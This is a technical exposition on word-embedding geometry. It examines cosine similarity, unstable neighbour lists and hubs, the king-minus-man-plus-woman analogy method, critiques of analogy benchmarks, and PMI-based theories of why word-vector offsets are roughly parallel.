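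A plot can also make a relation look more regular than it is. For example, the offsets between countries and their nationalities look parallel in a principal-component plot. But when Liu and colleagues compared these offsets in all 300 dimensions, most pairs of offsets had a cosine distance of 0.3 to 0.5, well short of parallel. This surprised one of the language researchers working with them, because the relation was one of the best-looking of the 14 in the dataset.

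Choosing axes with the help of labels can also make unrelated word pairs look parallel. For 30 random pairs of words in 300 dimensions, finding an axis on which every offset has a length of exactly 1 means solving 30 equations with 300 unknowns, which is nearly always possible. A second axis, found in the same way, can reduce every offset to 0. On a map with these two axes, the lines joining the 30 pairs are all parallel.

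Liu and colleagues therefore added a control. They fitted their projection to many sets of random pairs, measured how far the lines in each plot were from parallel, and compared the result for the real relation with the range for random pairs. Singular and plural nouns fell clearly outside that range. Countries and capitals did better than adjectives and their opposites. They admit that random pairs are an easy standard to beat, and suggest drawing the pairs from two fixed categories instead. That would be a much better test, because even countries and cities paired at random share the general difference between countries and cities.

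They also checked their classifier's direction on words that had not been used to choose it. They ranked the 10,000 most frequent words along the direction from "-ing" verbs to "-ed" verbs and looked at the words at each end. These words had the right form in word2vec vectors, but the lists from GloVe contained several mistakes.

### Unstable lists, hubs and the choice of cosine

Every word has ten nearest neighbours, even if none of them is close. In 300 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.06 of zero. In a vocabulary of 30,000 random vectors, each vector's ten nearest neighbours would still have cosines of roughly 0.20 to 0.23 with it. Consecutive cosines in the list would differ by a few thousandths, so a slight change to the vectors would produce a different list. Real embeddings have much more structure, but the lower part of a list may be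 as fragile when many words have nearly the same cosine with the query word.

Word vectors change from one training run to the next, as Zobnin's two runs showed, and Heimerl and Gleicher note that settings such as the number of dimensions matter too. Some of the difference between runs is rotation, which does not change a word's neighbours, so Olah proposed comparing networks through their tables of pairwise distances. The remaining differences do affect neighbours, and a simple way to measure them is to count how many words two runs' top-ten lists share. Two lists drawn at random from 30,000 words would share 0.003 words on average, so an overlap of three is overwhelming evidence of common structure. Even so, seven of the ten words on which someone based a name would be missing from the second run's list.

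Chance variation between training runs matters most when a study's finding is a change in a neighbour list. Some linguists study how a word's meaning has shifted by comparing its neighbours in embeddings trained on texts from different eras. Unless they also compare two runs on texts from the same era, they can't tell how much of the change is historical and how much is due to chance.

Another objection is that neighbour lists can contain hubs, words that appear among the neighbours of a great many others. If every word lists ten neighbours, the average word appears on ten lists, but the appearances need not be spread evenly. Take 300 words whose vectors are all at right angles to one another, and add one word that points along their average. Its cosine with each of the 300 is 1/√300, or about 0.06, while their cosines with one another are 0. The added word is therefore the nearest neighbour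 of all 300, although it is hardly similar to any of them. Someone who reads one list at a time would take it for a meaningful neighbour, but counting how many lists each word appears on shows that it is a hub.

Two-dimensional maps can't show hubs faithfully. On a plane, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most five others, because any two of those neighbours must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from it. A map that includes the hub must misplace nearly all of the other 300 words or give them new nearest neighbours.

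The most basic objection is to cosine itself, because the same model can have many sets of cosines, as the stretched toy vectors showed. Steck and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, then training a linear model with 50 dimensions to predict which items each user would choose. Three ways of rescaling the dimensions left the predictions unchanged but gave very different similarities between items. They compared these similarities with the true groups only by eye, and used no words or deep networks. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, which is plausible but was not tested. Their suggested remedies include training the model on cosine from the start, so that the measure matches what the model learned, and correcting for item popularity before or during training. They note that word2vec made a similar correction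 by adjusting for word frequency.

Word frequency also distorts cosine similarity in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that gives every occurrence of a word its own vector. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between these vectors were too low for frequent words compared with human judgements, even after they controlled for words with several meanings. They suspect that frequent and rare words occupy differently shaped regions of the space, but have a formal argument only for two dimensions.

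Neighbour lists can also mislead when the vectors are anisotropic, meaning that they favour some directions over others, for example because they all share a large common component. Suppose a query word has length 1, a second word has length 1 and a cosine of 0 with the query, and a third has length 3 and a cosine of 0.5. The third is the better neighbour. Now add to all three the same vector of length 3, at right angles to them. The second word's cosine with the query becomes 0.90 and the third's becomes 0.78. Both words now look close to the query, and the unrelated one ranks first. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given model, which would catch such failures before anyone reads the list.

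## Word arithmetic and the king–queen analogy

The best-known result about word vectors is that king minus man plus woman is close to queen. The idea behind the calculation is forty years older. The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people hold concepts as points in a space, and that the relation between two concepts is the difference between their points. They built their space by multidimensional scaling, which places items so that the distances between them match how dissimilar they are. To complete "rat is to pig as goat is to ...", a person would start at goat, move the same distance and direction as from rat to pig, and pick the animal nearest to that spot. This is called the "parallelogram model" because the four animals roughly form a parallelogram.

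In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) tried word arithmetic on vectors from a recurrent network similar to Elman's but larger. If adding the same offset to a word's vector turns "man" into "woman", "uncle" into "aunt" and "king" into "queen", the offset looks very much like a feature the network has learned.

### The vector-offset method

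To solve "a is to b as c is to ?", the method searches the vocabulary for the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with b − a + c:

$$\arg\max_{x}\ \cos(x,\; b - a + c)$$

The table shows five made-up word vectors. All have length 7, so they differ only in direction. Woman minus man is (0, 1, −1), and adding this to king gives (2, 4, 5).

| Word | Vector | Cosine with king | Cosine with king − man + woman |
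|---|---|---|---|
| king | (2, 3, 6) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| queen | (2, 6, 3) | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| throne | (−2, 3, 6) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| man | (6, 2, 3) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| woman | (6, 3, 2) | 0.67 | 0.72 |

"Throne" is the nearest neighbour of "king", and adding the offset from "man" to "woman" moves "queen" ahead of "throne". But the nearest word to the result is still "king". The method returns "queen" only because it excludes "king", "man" and "woman" from the search.

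### The 2013 test sets

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good is to best as smart is to ?". Their best vectors, which combined several networks and had 1,600 numbers per word, got 39.6% right. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, trained on the same text, got 16.5% at best. Random guessing would get a small fraction of one percent right.

A second test set, usually called the Google set, became the standard. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues introduced it along with the word2vec models in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). They were dissatisfied with the usual practice of judging a printed table of neighbours by intuition. They listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations, five semantic (such as capital and country) and nine grammatical (such as singular and plural), and joined the pairs into 8,869 semantic and 10,675 grammatical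 questions. Only an exact match counts as correct.

The best model was skip-gram, which learns word vectors by predicting the words near a given word. With 1,000 numbers per word and six billion words of news text, it answered 65.6% of the questions correctly. A published set of Collobert and Weston's vectors got 11.0%, although their neighbour lists had looked excellent. Those two models were trained on different amounts of text, but skip-gram also beat the recurrent network when both used the same text and 640 numbers per word. It answered 55% of the semantic questions correctly, compared with 9% for the recurrent network.

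Mikolov and colleagues also published 30 answers to their own examples and estimated that these would score only about 60% under the exact-match rule. Given copper and Cu, the method matched zinc with Zn and gold with Au, but uranium with "plutonium". Given Japan and sushi, it matched Germany with bratwurst, France with tapas and the USA with pizza. Many of the errors are words of the right general kind, which suggests that the method finds that kind of word more reliably than it applies the relation.

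Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, found that the Google set is easy to game. Every word in it occurs in at least two of the four positions, so a program can choose among 905 words instead of a vocabulary of 300,000. In 85% of cases, the third word alone determines the answer. A program that exploited these patterns scored 98.7%. Church then tested published word2vec vectors on 190 questions adapted from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, such as "audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to ?" (hypocrisy). Accuracy was 1%, compared with 91% for comparatives like young and younger. Church removed the SAT's five answer options, so the 1% isn't comparable to a student's score, but the Google questions had no options either.

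Many of the Google questions don't require much understanding. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, point out that anyone who sees "try, trying" can complete the made-up verb "zoop" without knowing what it means. The question is harder for a word vector model than for a person because the model has no access to spelling, but a correct answer is still evidence about verb forms rather than analogy in general.

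### The excluded words

Mikolov and colleagues mention the rule about discarding the question words only in a parenthesis. Linzen (2016) removed this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. With skip-gram vectors and the Google questions, the nearest word to b − a + c was then c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) found a similar pattern in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, using GloVe vectors and a broader set of questions. The nearest word was most often c, and the right answer was about as unlikely to be nearest as any unrelated word.

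Excluding the question words is sensible in a program for solving analogies, and Linzen concedes in a footnote that a person would rule them out too. The exclusion becomes a problem when people cite the program's accuracy as evidence about the geometry, because without it the nearest word to king minus man plus woman is king.

A little algebra shows how demanding the test is without the rule. If all vectors have length 1, ranking words by cosine is the same as ranking them by the dot product x·(b − a + c). The right answer d beats c when

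$$(d-c)\cdot(b-a) \;>\; 1 - c\cdot d \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d-c\rVert^2$$

If the two offsets have the same length, this requires a cosine above 0.5 between them. Offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would fail, even though they are much more similar than random directions, which have cosines near zero in 300 dimensions. Offsets can also fail because their lengths differ. In the toy example, queen minus king is (0, 3, −3), which is parallel to woman minus man but three times as long, and king is still the nearest word. So the 93% doesn't prove that real offsets point in unrelated directions. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) separates these possibilities and concludes that the arithmetic fails because the offsets are not similar enough, not because they are short.

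The rule can also make a question impossible to answer correctly. Given "snow is to white as sugar is to ?", the method cannot answer "white" because that word is in the question. Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the similarity of b and d but drops when the two are nearly identical, and they attribute the drop to questions of this kind. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", the method cannot answer "doctor" either, which matters for claims about biased analogies.

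### How much of the score comes from the offset

Once the question words are excluded as answers, the right answer may simply be the nearest remaining word. Linzen tested this by removing parts of the formula. One baseline drops a and finds the word nearest to b + c. Another drops both a and b and finds the word nearest to c. The table gives their overall accuracy on the Google set for three sets of skip-gram vectors, each trained with a different number of context words on either side of the target word.

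| Words on each side | Full formula | Without a | Only c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

Overall, the offset more than doubles the score, although people often cite these baselines as a debunking. The baselines do show that accuracy is a poor measure of how consistent the offsets are. The vectors in the first row have the lowest accuracy but gain the most from the offset, so they provide the best evidence for consistent offsets.

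Average accuracy also obscures relations where the offset contributes very little. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of c gave the correct answer 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which moves away from the expected answer, was still correct 45% of the time. A correct plural therefore mostly shows that the vectors for "banana" and "bananas" are close together.

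Linzen also reversed each question. A consistent offset should work equally well in both directions, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average, from 69% to 17% for cities and states and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals. The changes correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline, so much of the difference came from which words lie near c.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already explained why neighbours matter so much. For vectors of length 1, the formula is equivalent to choosing the x that maximises

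$$\cos(x, c) - \cos(x, a) + \cos(x, b)$$

Finding queen therefore means finding a word similar to king and to woman but not to man. In the toy example, queen scores 0.82 − 0.67 + 0.73 = 0.88 and throne scores 0.84 − 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.78. Only the last two terms involve the offset, and together they equal x's score on b − a, up to a constant factor.

Church printed the three cosines for each of the top ten answers to the king question, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. These cosines show what the offset contributes to the example. The last column below is the cosine with woman minus the cosine with man.

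| Answer | Overall score | Cosine with king | Contribution of woman − man |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 0.71 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| monarch | 0.62 | 0.64 | +0.06 |
| princess | 0.59 | 0.52 | +0.15 |
| crown prince | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| prince | 0.54 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| kings | 0.52 | 0.71 | −0.12 |
| queen consort | 0.52 | 0.45 | +0.14 |
| queens | 0.52 | 0.47 | +0.11 |
| sultan | 0.51 | 0.59 | −0.01 |
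| monarchy | 0.51 | 0.49 | +0.08 |

Church was unimpressed, because only two of the ten words have the right gender and number. The count should be three, since the table mislabels "queen consort" as masculine. But the last column separates the words by gender better than the ranking does. The four words for women have the four highest values, and "kings", which is closer to "king" than "queen" is, has the lowest. The offset seems to track gender, at least among royal words, but its effect is small compared with the similarity to "king", so "monarch" and "crown prince" still rank near the top.

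### Multiplying similarities and counting words

This imbalance between the terms can produce wrong answers. Levy and Goldberg tested the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?" The method returned Mosul, a city in Iraq, instead of Iraq. They reported cosines for two kinds of vector, and the table shows those for vectors built from plain word counts.

| | England | London | Baghdad | Sum | Product |
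|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq is more than one and a half times as similar to England as Mosul is, presumably because both are countries. In a sum, this difference of 0.018 loses to a difference of 0.038 in similarity to Baghdad. So Levy and Goldberg multiplied instead:

$$\arg\max_x \frac{\cos(x,b)\,\cos(x,c)}{\cos(x,a)+0.001}$$

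The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Cosines between neural vectors can be negative, so the method first rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. A product depends on ratios, so small similarities count as much as large ones, and Iraq gets the highest score. The formula uses no offset or parallelogram, yet multiplication modestly raised the accuracy of word2vec vectors on the Google set, from 62.7% to 66.7%.

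The count vectors gained much more, rising from 45.1% to 68.2%, about the same score as word2vec. These vectors involve no neural network. Each number records how strongly a word is associated with one neighbouring word in one position, such as "majesty" immediately before it. Levy and Goldberg concluded that word2vec's network preserves patterns already present in the counts rather than discovering new ones. Rosenberg's check on NETtalk had a similar result, since most of the network's map of the vowels was already present in English spelling.

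People can also read the coordinates of count vectors. To see what "woman" and "queen" have in common, Levy and Goldberg multiplied their vectors coordinate by coordinate and looked at the largest products. The top contexts were mostly names of historical queens, such as Adeliza and Nzinga. When they sorted the shared contexts by frequency instead, they found "she", "her" and a long list of common women's names. In these vectors, at least, the shared property consists of many separate patterns of word use.

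Levy and Goldberg also tried matching the offsets directly, by looking for the word x for which x − c points most nearly the same way as b − a, no matter how far x is from c. Word2vec's accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.7% to 14.5%, although this method should work well if an offset is a precise feature. Many words in the vocabulary lie in roughly the right direction from king but have nothing to do with royalty. Matching directions did better than the usual method, with 44.8% against 38.5%, when the task was only to rank a few dozen given word pairs by how well they fit a relation. So the direction carries some information about the relation, but too little to pick one word out of 190,000.

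The mistakes fit this account. In questions about verbs, the method was over ten times as likely to return the wrong form of the right verb as the right form of the wrong verb, because similarity to c supplies the verb but the form has to come from the offset. The method also often repeated the same wrong answer. With word2vec vectors, it wrongly answered "Fresno" to 82 questions about cities and states. Wrong answers that it gave at least ten times for the same relation made up 39% of its errors.

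### Relations without a constant offset

Some relations can't be constant offsets in any set of vectors. If every city's offset to its state were exactly δ, Chicago and Springfield would both be at Illinois − δ, so they would have the same vector. The same is true of any relation that maps several words to one, such as country to language. A relation that holds in both directions can't have a nonzero offset, because if couch is sofa + δ and sofa is couch + δ, then δ is zero. Relations that form chains also fail. If the offsets from dog to mammal and from mammal to animal are both δ, then the offset from dog to animal is 2δ, although that pair also links a kind to a broader kind. Only a one-to-one relation with a definite direction can have the same nonzero offset for every pair, and the Google set consists largely of such relations.

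Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. Its 40 relations, with 50 word pairs each, are divided equally among inflection (student, students), derivation (home, homeless), dictionary relations such as synonyms and parts, and general knowledge. All relations have equal weight in BATS, whereas more than half of the semantic questions in the Google set are about capitals. BATS also accepts several answers where appropriate. The GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS.

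Gladkova and colleagues give exact scores by relation for vectors they made from word counts by singular value decomposition. These vectors scored 22.1% overall, lower than GloVe, but did poorly on the same relations.

| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capital to country | Athens, Greece | 77% |
| Singular to plural | student, students | 71% |
| Opposites without degrees | up, down | 33% |
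| Male to female | actor, actress | 25% |
| Verb to "re-" verb | create, recreate | 24% |
| Exact synonyms | sofa, couch | 16% |
| Whole to part | car, engine | 3% |
| Animal to young | cat, kitten | 2% |
| Noun to "-less" | home, homeless | 0% |

The male–female score is surprisingly low, given that the most famous example uses this relation. Church's word2vec vectors scored 85% on the family words in the Google set, such as uncle and aunt, but both the vectors and the word pairs differ, so it's hard to say how much each contributes to the gap. The impossibility argument also doesn't explain every failure in the table, since the relation in "home, homeless" scored zero even though it is one-to-one and has a clear direction.

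The distance between words explains some of the remaining variation in accuracy. Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by the cosines between their words and found that GloVe was less accurate when the words were farther apart, for nearly every pair of positions in the analogy. Its accuracy was 59% for inflections, 26% for general knowledge and 8% for derivations. The researchers suggest that "happiness" occurs in quite different contexts from "happy" because it is a different part of speech, which puts their vectors farther apart. If the offset between a and b were a reliable guide, the distance to the answer should matter much less.

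Word vectors can contain information about a relation even when the analogy fails. Rogers and colleagues cite experiments in which a method trained on many examples of each relation recovered some relations that the offset method had missed. The vectors contained those relations in some form other than a constant offset.

### Human and language-model analogies

The parallelogram model began as a theory of how people reason by analogy, and psychologists have since used word embeddings to test it against human judgements. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared it with people's ratings of how similar two relations are. The model fitted some relations better than others, and they argued that the geometry of vector spaces limits how well it can match human judgements. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) asked people to complete 846 analogies.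 The parallelogram predicted the most popular answers fairly well, but ranking words by their similarity to c, the third word of the analogy, accounted better for the full set of answers.

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the theory was wrong or people were just bad at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. For the 588 problems with labelled relations, 390 people then rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the human and model answers preserved the relation. Five of the six models received higher average ratings than humans, by up to 0.18 points. When they compared only the most common answers, no model scored higher than the humans.

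Liu, Marjieh and colleagues tested whether people preferred answers that better fit the parallelogram, measuring how parallel the two offsets were in GloVe vectors. Where the models' answers were more parallel than the human ones, people tended to rate them higher, but greater similarity to c did not help. The researchers also controlled for word frequency. This is decent evidence that the parallelogram captures part of what makes an analogy good, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between parallelism and ratings was 0.19, so parallelism accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings. The parallelogram's first guess matched a human answer 4.8% of the time.

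In the same study, the researchers repeated the parallelogram analysis with the words' internal vectors from four of the language models. Parallelism in GloVe predicted the ratings with a standardised coefficient of 0.19, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for the models' own vectors. A language model can evidently produce good analogies without its internal vectors forming good parallelograms, at least in the layers and word positions examined. The "support for the parallelogram theory" in the paper's title therefore concerns which analogies people like.

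### Offsets that share an endpoint

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, directly examined offsets inside language models. They made a vector for each of 18 water words, such as "icy water" and "steam", and for each temperature from −20 to 110 °C. Each vector was the model's average internal state on texts about the concept minus its average on other texts. They calculated offsets within each domain, such as from icy water to boiling water and from 1 °C to 100 °C.

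If the model had one "warmer" direction, corresponding offsets should be parallel. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine between corresponding offsets across domains was 0.07. Even within a domain, the average cosine between offsets was only 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius temperatures. Some of this misalignment could be noise, because the temperature vectors were often poor at making the model write about the right temperature.

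The two domains did resemble each other in a less direct way. Cowley and colleagues calculated how similar each offset was to every other offset in its own domain, and checked whether the two domains agreed on which pairs of offsets were most alike. The rank correlation was 0.62. When they repeated the comparison thousands of times with shuffled labels, so that "boiling water" might take the place of "snow", the average correlation was 0.31. The correct pairing was clearly better, but half of the apparent agreement remained after shuffling.

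The reason is that two offsets with an endpoint in common are similar anyway. Take three vectors x, y and z, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that they have nothing in common. For the offsets from x to y and from x to z,

$$\cos(y-x,\; z-x) = \frac{(y-x)\cdot(z-x)}{\lVert y-x\rVert\,\lVert z-x\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The cosine of 0.5 arises only because both offsets subtract x, although in a space of hundreds of dimensions a value that high would normally suggest a real relation. Likewise, the offsets from Peru to Spanish and from Bolivia to Spanish should be similar even if the vectors contain no general relation between countries and languages. Anyone who averages the cosines between offsets and compares the result with zero will find apparent relations in lists that repeat words this way. The right comparison is with shuffled pairs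 that reuse words in the same pattern.

Cowley and colleagues found similar agreement for three metaphors, including argument as war, and the offsets were again far from parallel. For comparisons between professions (doctor and patient against lawyer and client), only two of ten cases did better than the shuffled labels. These results show that a model can encode a relation in the arrangement of its vectors without a common offset. They don't rule out a shared gender direction among words for people, because water and Celsius temperatures are much further apart than king and man.

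### What is left of the offset as a feature

Mikolov and colleagues reported an improvement that is better evidence for shared features than the king example is. When they averaged the offsets of ten pairs instead of using one, accuracy rose by about ten points. This is what one would expect if each offset is a mixture of something common to the relation and something peculiar to the pair. Suppose that any two offsets for a relation have a cosine of 0.3. The average of ten of them has a cosine of 0.49 with an eleventh, because the peculiarities partly cancel:

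$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{(1 + 9 \times 0.3)/10}} \approx 0.49$$

On this reading, *woman* minus *man* is a rough estimate of a gender direction, mixed with other differences between the two words. For one-to-one relations such as gender, capitals and many inflections, the word pairs probably do share a direction, since using the offset gives much higher accuracy than Linzen's baselines. For most of the relations in BATS, the offset method provides little evidence of a shared direction.

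Even for gender, the analogy tests mainly measure coverage. They provide little evidence of selectivity, because the method searches near c and so rarely depends on how unrelated words like "table" score on the direction. They also don't show whether word2vec used the gender direction when it predicted neighbouring words, because the researchers added and subtracted the vectors themselves after training.

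## Why differences between word vectors are often parallel

Word2vec is trained to predict which words occur near each other, and its training objective has no term for the differences between word vectors. So if queen minus king is roughly parallel to woman minus man, the cause must be how often words occur together.

### Pointwise mutual information

Common words occur near almost everything, so raw counts are a poor measure of association. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a context word c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

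$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The table gives made-up counts for four words and four context words, with the PMI in brackets.

| | he | she | throne | street | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 30 (0.41) | 10 (−0.69) | 30 (0.59) | 10 (−0.85) | 80 |
| queen | 10 (−0.69) | 30 (0.41) | 30 (0.59) | 10 (−0.85) | 80 |
| man | 60 (0.41) | 20 (−0.69) | 20 (−0.51) | 60 (0.25) | 160 |
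| woman | 20 (−0.69) | 60 (0.41) | 20 (−0.51) | 60 (0.25) | 160 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 100 | 140 | 480 |

By chance, "king" and "he" would occur together 80 × 120 / 480 = 20 times. They do so 30 times, so their PMI is log 1.5, or 0.41. "Man" is twice as common as "king" but has the same PMI with "he".

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), showed that a common form of skip-gram approximates a table like this one. In this form, called negative sampling, the training program draws k random pairs for every real pair of a word and a context word, and the model learns to tell real pairs from random ones. It estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the dot product of the word's vector and the context word's vector. With k = 5, the model sees "king" with "he" 30 times as a real pair and about 5 × 20 = 100 times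 as a random one. The part of the objective that concerns this pair is

$$30\log\sigma(x) + 100\log\sigma(-x)$$

This is largest when σ(x) = 30/130, which means that x = log(30/100) = −1.20. That is the PMI of 0.41 minus log 5. In general, the best dot product for any pair is

$$w\cdot c = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

Skip-gram therefore implicitly factorises the PMI table, shifted by a constant. It fits two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, so that their product reproduces the large one.

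The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value. Levy and Goldberg's table had 189,533 rows and as many columns, and their vectors had at most 1,000 numbers, so training could only approximate the match. It favours frequent pairs because errors on them add more to the loss. This weighting may affect performance on analogies. When Levy and Goldberg compressed a similar table with singular value decomposition, which weights all cells equally, the best result on grammar questions was 45%, against 63% for skip-gram. They suspected that the difference in weighting caused the gap, but they had also replaced the negative values in that table with zeros, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

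### The ratio argument

In the table, "he" is three times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and also three times as likely near "man" as near "woman". For "she" both ratios are one third, and for "throne" and "street" they are 1. Suppose the ratios match like this for every context word c:

$$\frac{p(c\mid \text{king})}{p(c\mid \text{queen})} = \frac{p(c\mid \text{man})}{p(c\mid \text{woman})}$$

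Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences of PMI. King minus queen is (1.10, −1.10, 0, 0) in the table, and so is man minus woman. Replacing each PMI with a dot product, and cancelling log k, gives

$$(\text{king} - \text{queen} - \text{man} + \text{woman})\cdot c = 0 \quad\text{for every } c$$

If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the two offsets must be equal.

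Pennington, Socher and Manning, who introduced GloVe in 2014, conjectured that offsets correspond to ratios. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved this in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) for skip-gram vectors that factorise the table exactly. Under that condition, equal offsets also imply equal ratios.

The offset king minus queen measures how much more likely each context word is to appear near "king" than near "queen". "He" contributes to it, but so does any other word that people write more often near one than near the other, for whatever reason. Equal offsets stay equal under any invertible linear change of coordinates, but such a change can alter the cosine similarity between offsets that are only roughly parallel.

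The argument leaves open why the ratios should match in real text, and how closely they need to.

### Paraphrases and their errors

*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) bases its explanation on paraphrase. The word "king" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the words that occur near "king" are distributed like the words that occur near "man" and "royal" when those two appear together. The analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" requires a paraphrase between two sets, {queen, man} and {king, woman}. Passages that contain both "queen" and "man" should have about the same context words as passages that contain both "king" and "woman".

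Writing K, Q, M and W for the four words, the gap between queen and king − man + woman, measured in PMI with a context word c, is

$$\rho_c + (\sigma_c^{KW} - \sigma_c^{QM}) - (\tau^{KW} - \tau^{QM})$$

The terms are:

- ρ is the paraphrase error, log p(c | Q, M) / p(c | K, W). It is zero if c is equally likely near both pairs.
- σ measures whether the two words of a pair depend on each other when c is nearby. For "king" and "woman" it is log p(K, W | c) / (p(K | c) p(W | c)).
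- τ measures the same dependence overall, log p(K, W) / (p(K) p(W)).

This formula holds for any four words, even with "throne" in place of "queen", though the errors should then be larger. The explanation therefore depends on the errors being small for real analogies. Allen and Hospedales define an analogy so that ρ is small, and they note that the dependence terms come in pairs with opposite signs. If "king" and "woman" depend on each other about as much as "queen" and "man" do, these terms cancel. A plain sum such as man + royal has no second pair to cancel its dependence terms, and word2vec's log k doesn't cancel either, so sums should be less accurate than analogies. In Allen and Hospedales's worked example, the total error was smallest for "queen", but this is one example, and Ethayarajh and colleagues object that the theory has not been tested systematically.

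Allen and Hospedales drop several assumptions of earlier proofs. One proof, based on a random-walk model of text, assumed a particular distribution of word vectors. It also assumed that a word has the same vector whether it is the target word or a context word. This can't be right, because a word's PMI with itself would then be the squared length of its vector, which is never negative, but some words occur near themselves less often than chance, which makes their PMI with themselves negative. Another proof assumed that all words are equally common.

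They still assume that the model roughly preserves addition when it compresses each word's row of PMI values to a few hundred numbers. Least-squares compression preserves addition exactly. They don't prove the assumption for word2vec, and rely partly on the observation that its vectors behave linearly, which is close to what they set out to explain.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' second theorem is about distances. Under their assumptions, the squared distance between the vectors of two words x and y falls linearly as PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) rises. Equal offsets have equal lengths, so this sum must be the same for every pair in an analogy. Across the 14 relations of the Google set, accuracy was lower where the sum varied more (a correlation of −0.70).

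The proof is weaker than this evidence. Allen and Hospedales objected that in more than two dimensions, a four-sided figure can have opposite sides of equal length without being a parallelogram. A revised version of the proof requires the four corners to lie in a plane, but that isn't enough. For example, the offsets from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and from (1, 1) to (4, 0) have the same length, and the two starting points are as far apart as the two endpoints, yet the offsets aren't parallel. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) adds that typical embeddings have far too few dimensions for the exact factorisation the theorem requires.

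### Words as combinations of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain why the ratios would match. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, each attribute multiplies two words' co-occurrence, relative to chance, by 1 + s if the words agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1. If s is 0.64 for royalty and 0.36 for gender, "king" and "queen", which agree on royalty and differ on gender, occur together (1 + 0.64) × (1 − 0.36), or about 1.05, times as often as chance.

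Changing a word from male to female then multiplies its co-occurrence with c by a factor that depends only on the gender of c. This factor is the same for royal and non-royal words, so the ratios match exactly.

Korchinski and colleagues then look for the vectors whose dot products best reproduce the table of co-occurrences for a given number of dimensions. Each new dimension captures the strongest remaining pattern. The first has the same value for every word, the second represents the strongest attribute, and so on. They do this for a vocabulary of four words. With the strengths above and without an overall scale, the vectors are as follows.

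| Word | Two dimensions | Three dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, −0.8) | (1, −0.8, −0.6) | (1, −0.8, −0.6, 0.48) |
| woman | (1, −0.8) | (1, −0.8, 0.6) | (1, −0.8, 0.6, −0.48) |
| king | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8, −0.6) | (1, 0.8, −0.6, −0.48) |
| queen | (1, 0.8) | (1, 0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.48) |

With two dimensions, the vectors encode royalty but not gender. King − man + woman is (1, 0.8), which is the vector of both "king" and "queen", so the analogy has no unique answer. A third dimension encodes gender, and the result becomes (1, 0.8, 0.6), the vector of "queen". Relations that depend on weaker attributes should therefore need more dimensions.

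The analogy fails because of the fourth dimension, which encodes the product of the two attributes. The vector king − man + woman becomes (1, 0.8, 0.6, −1.44), which is 1.92 away from "queen" but only 1.54 away from "king".

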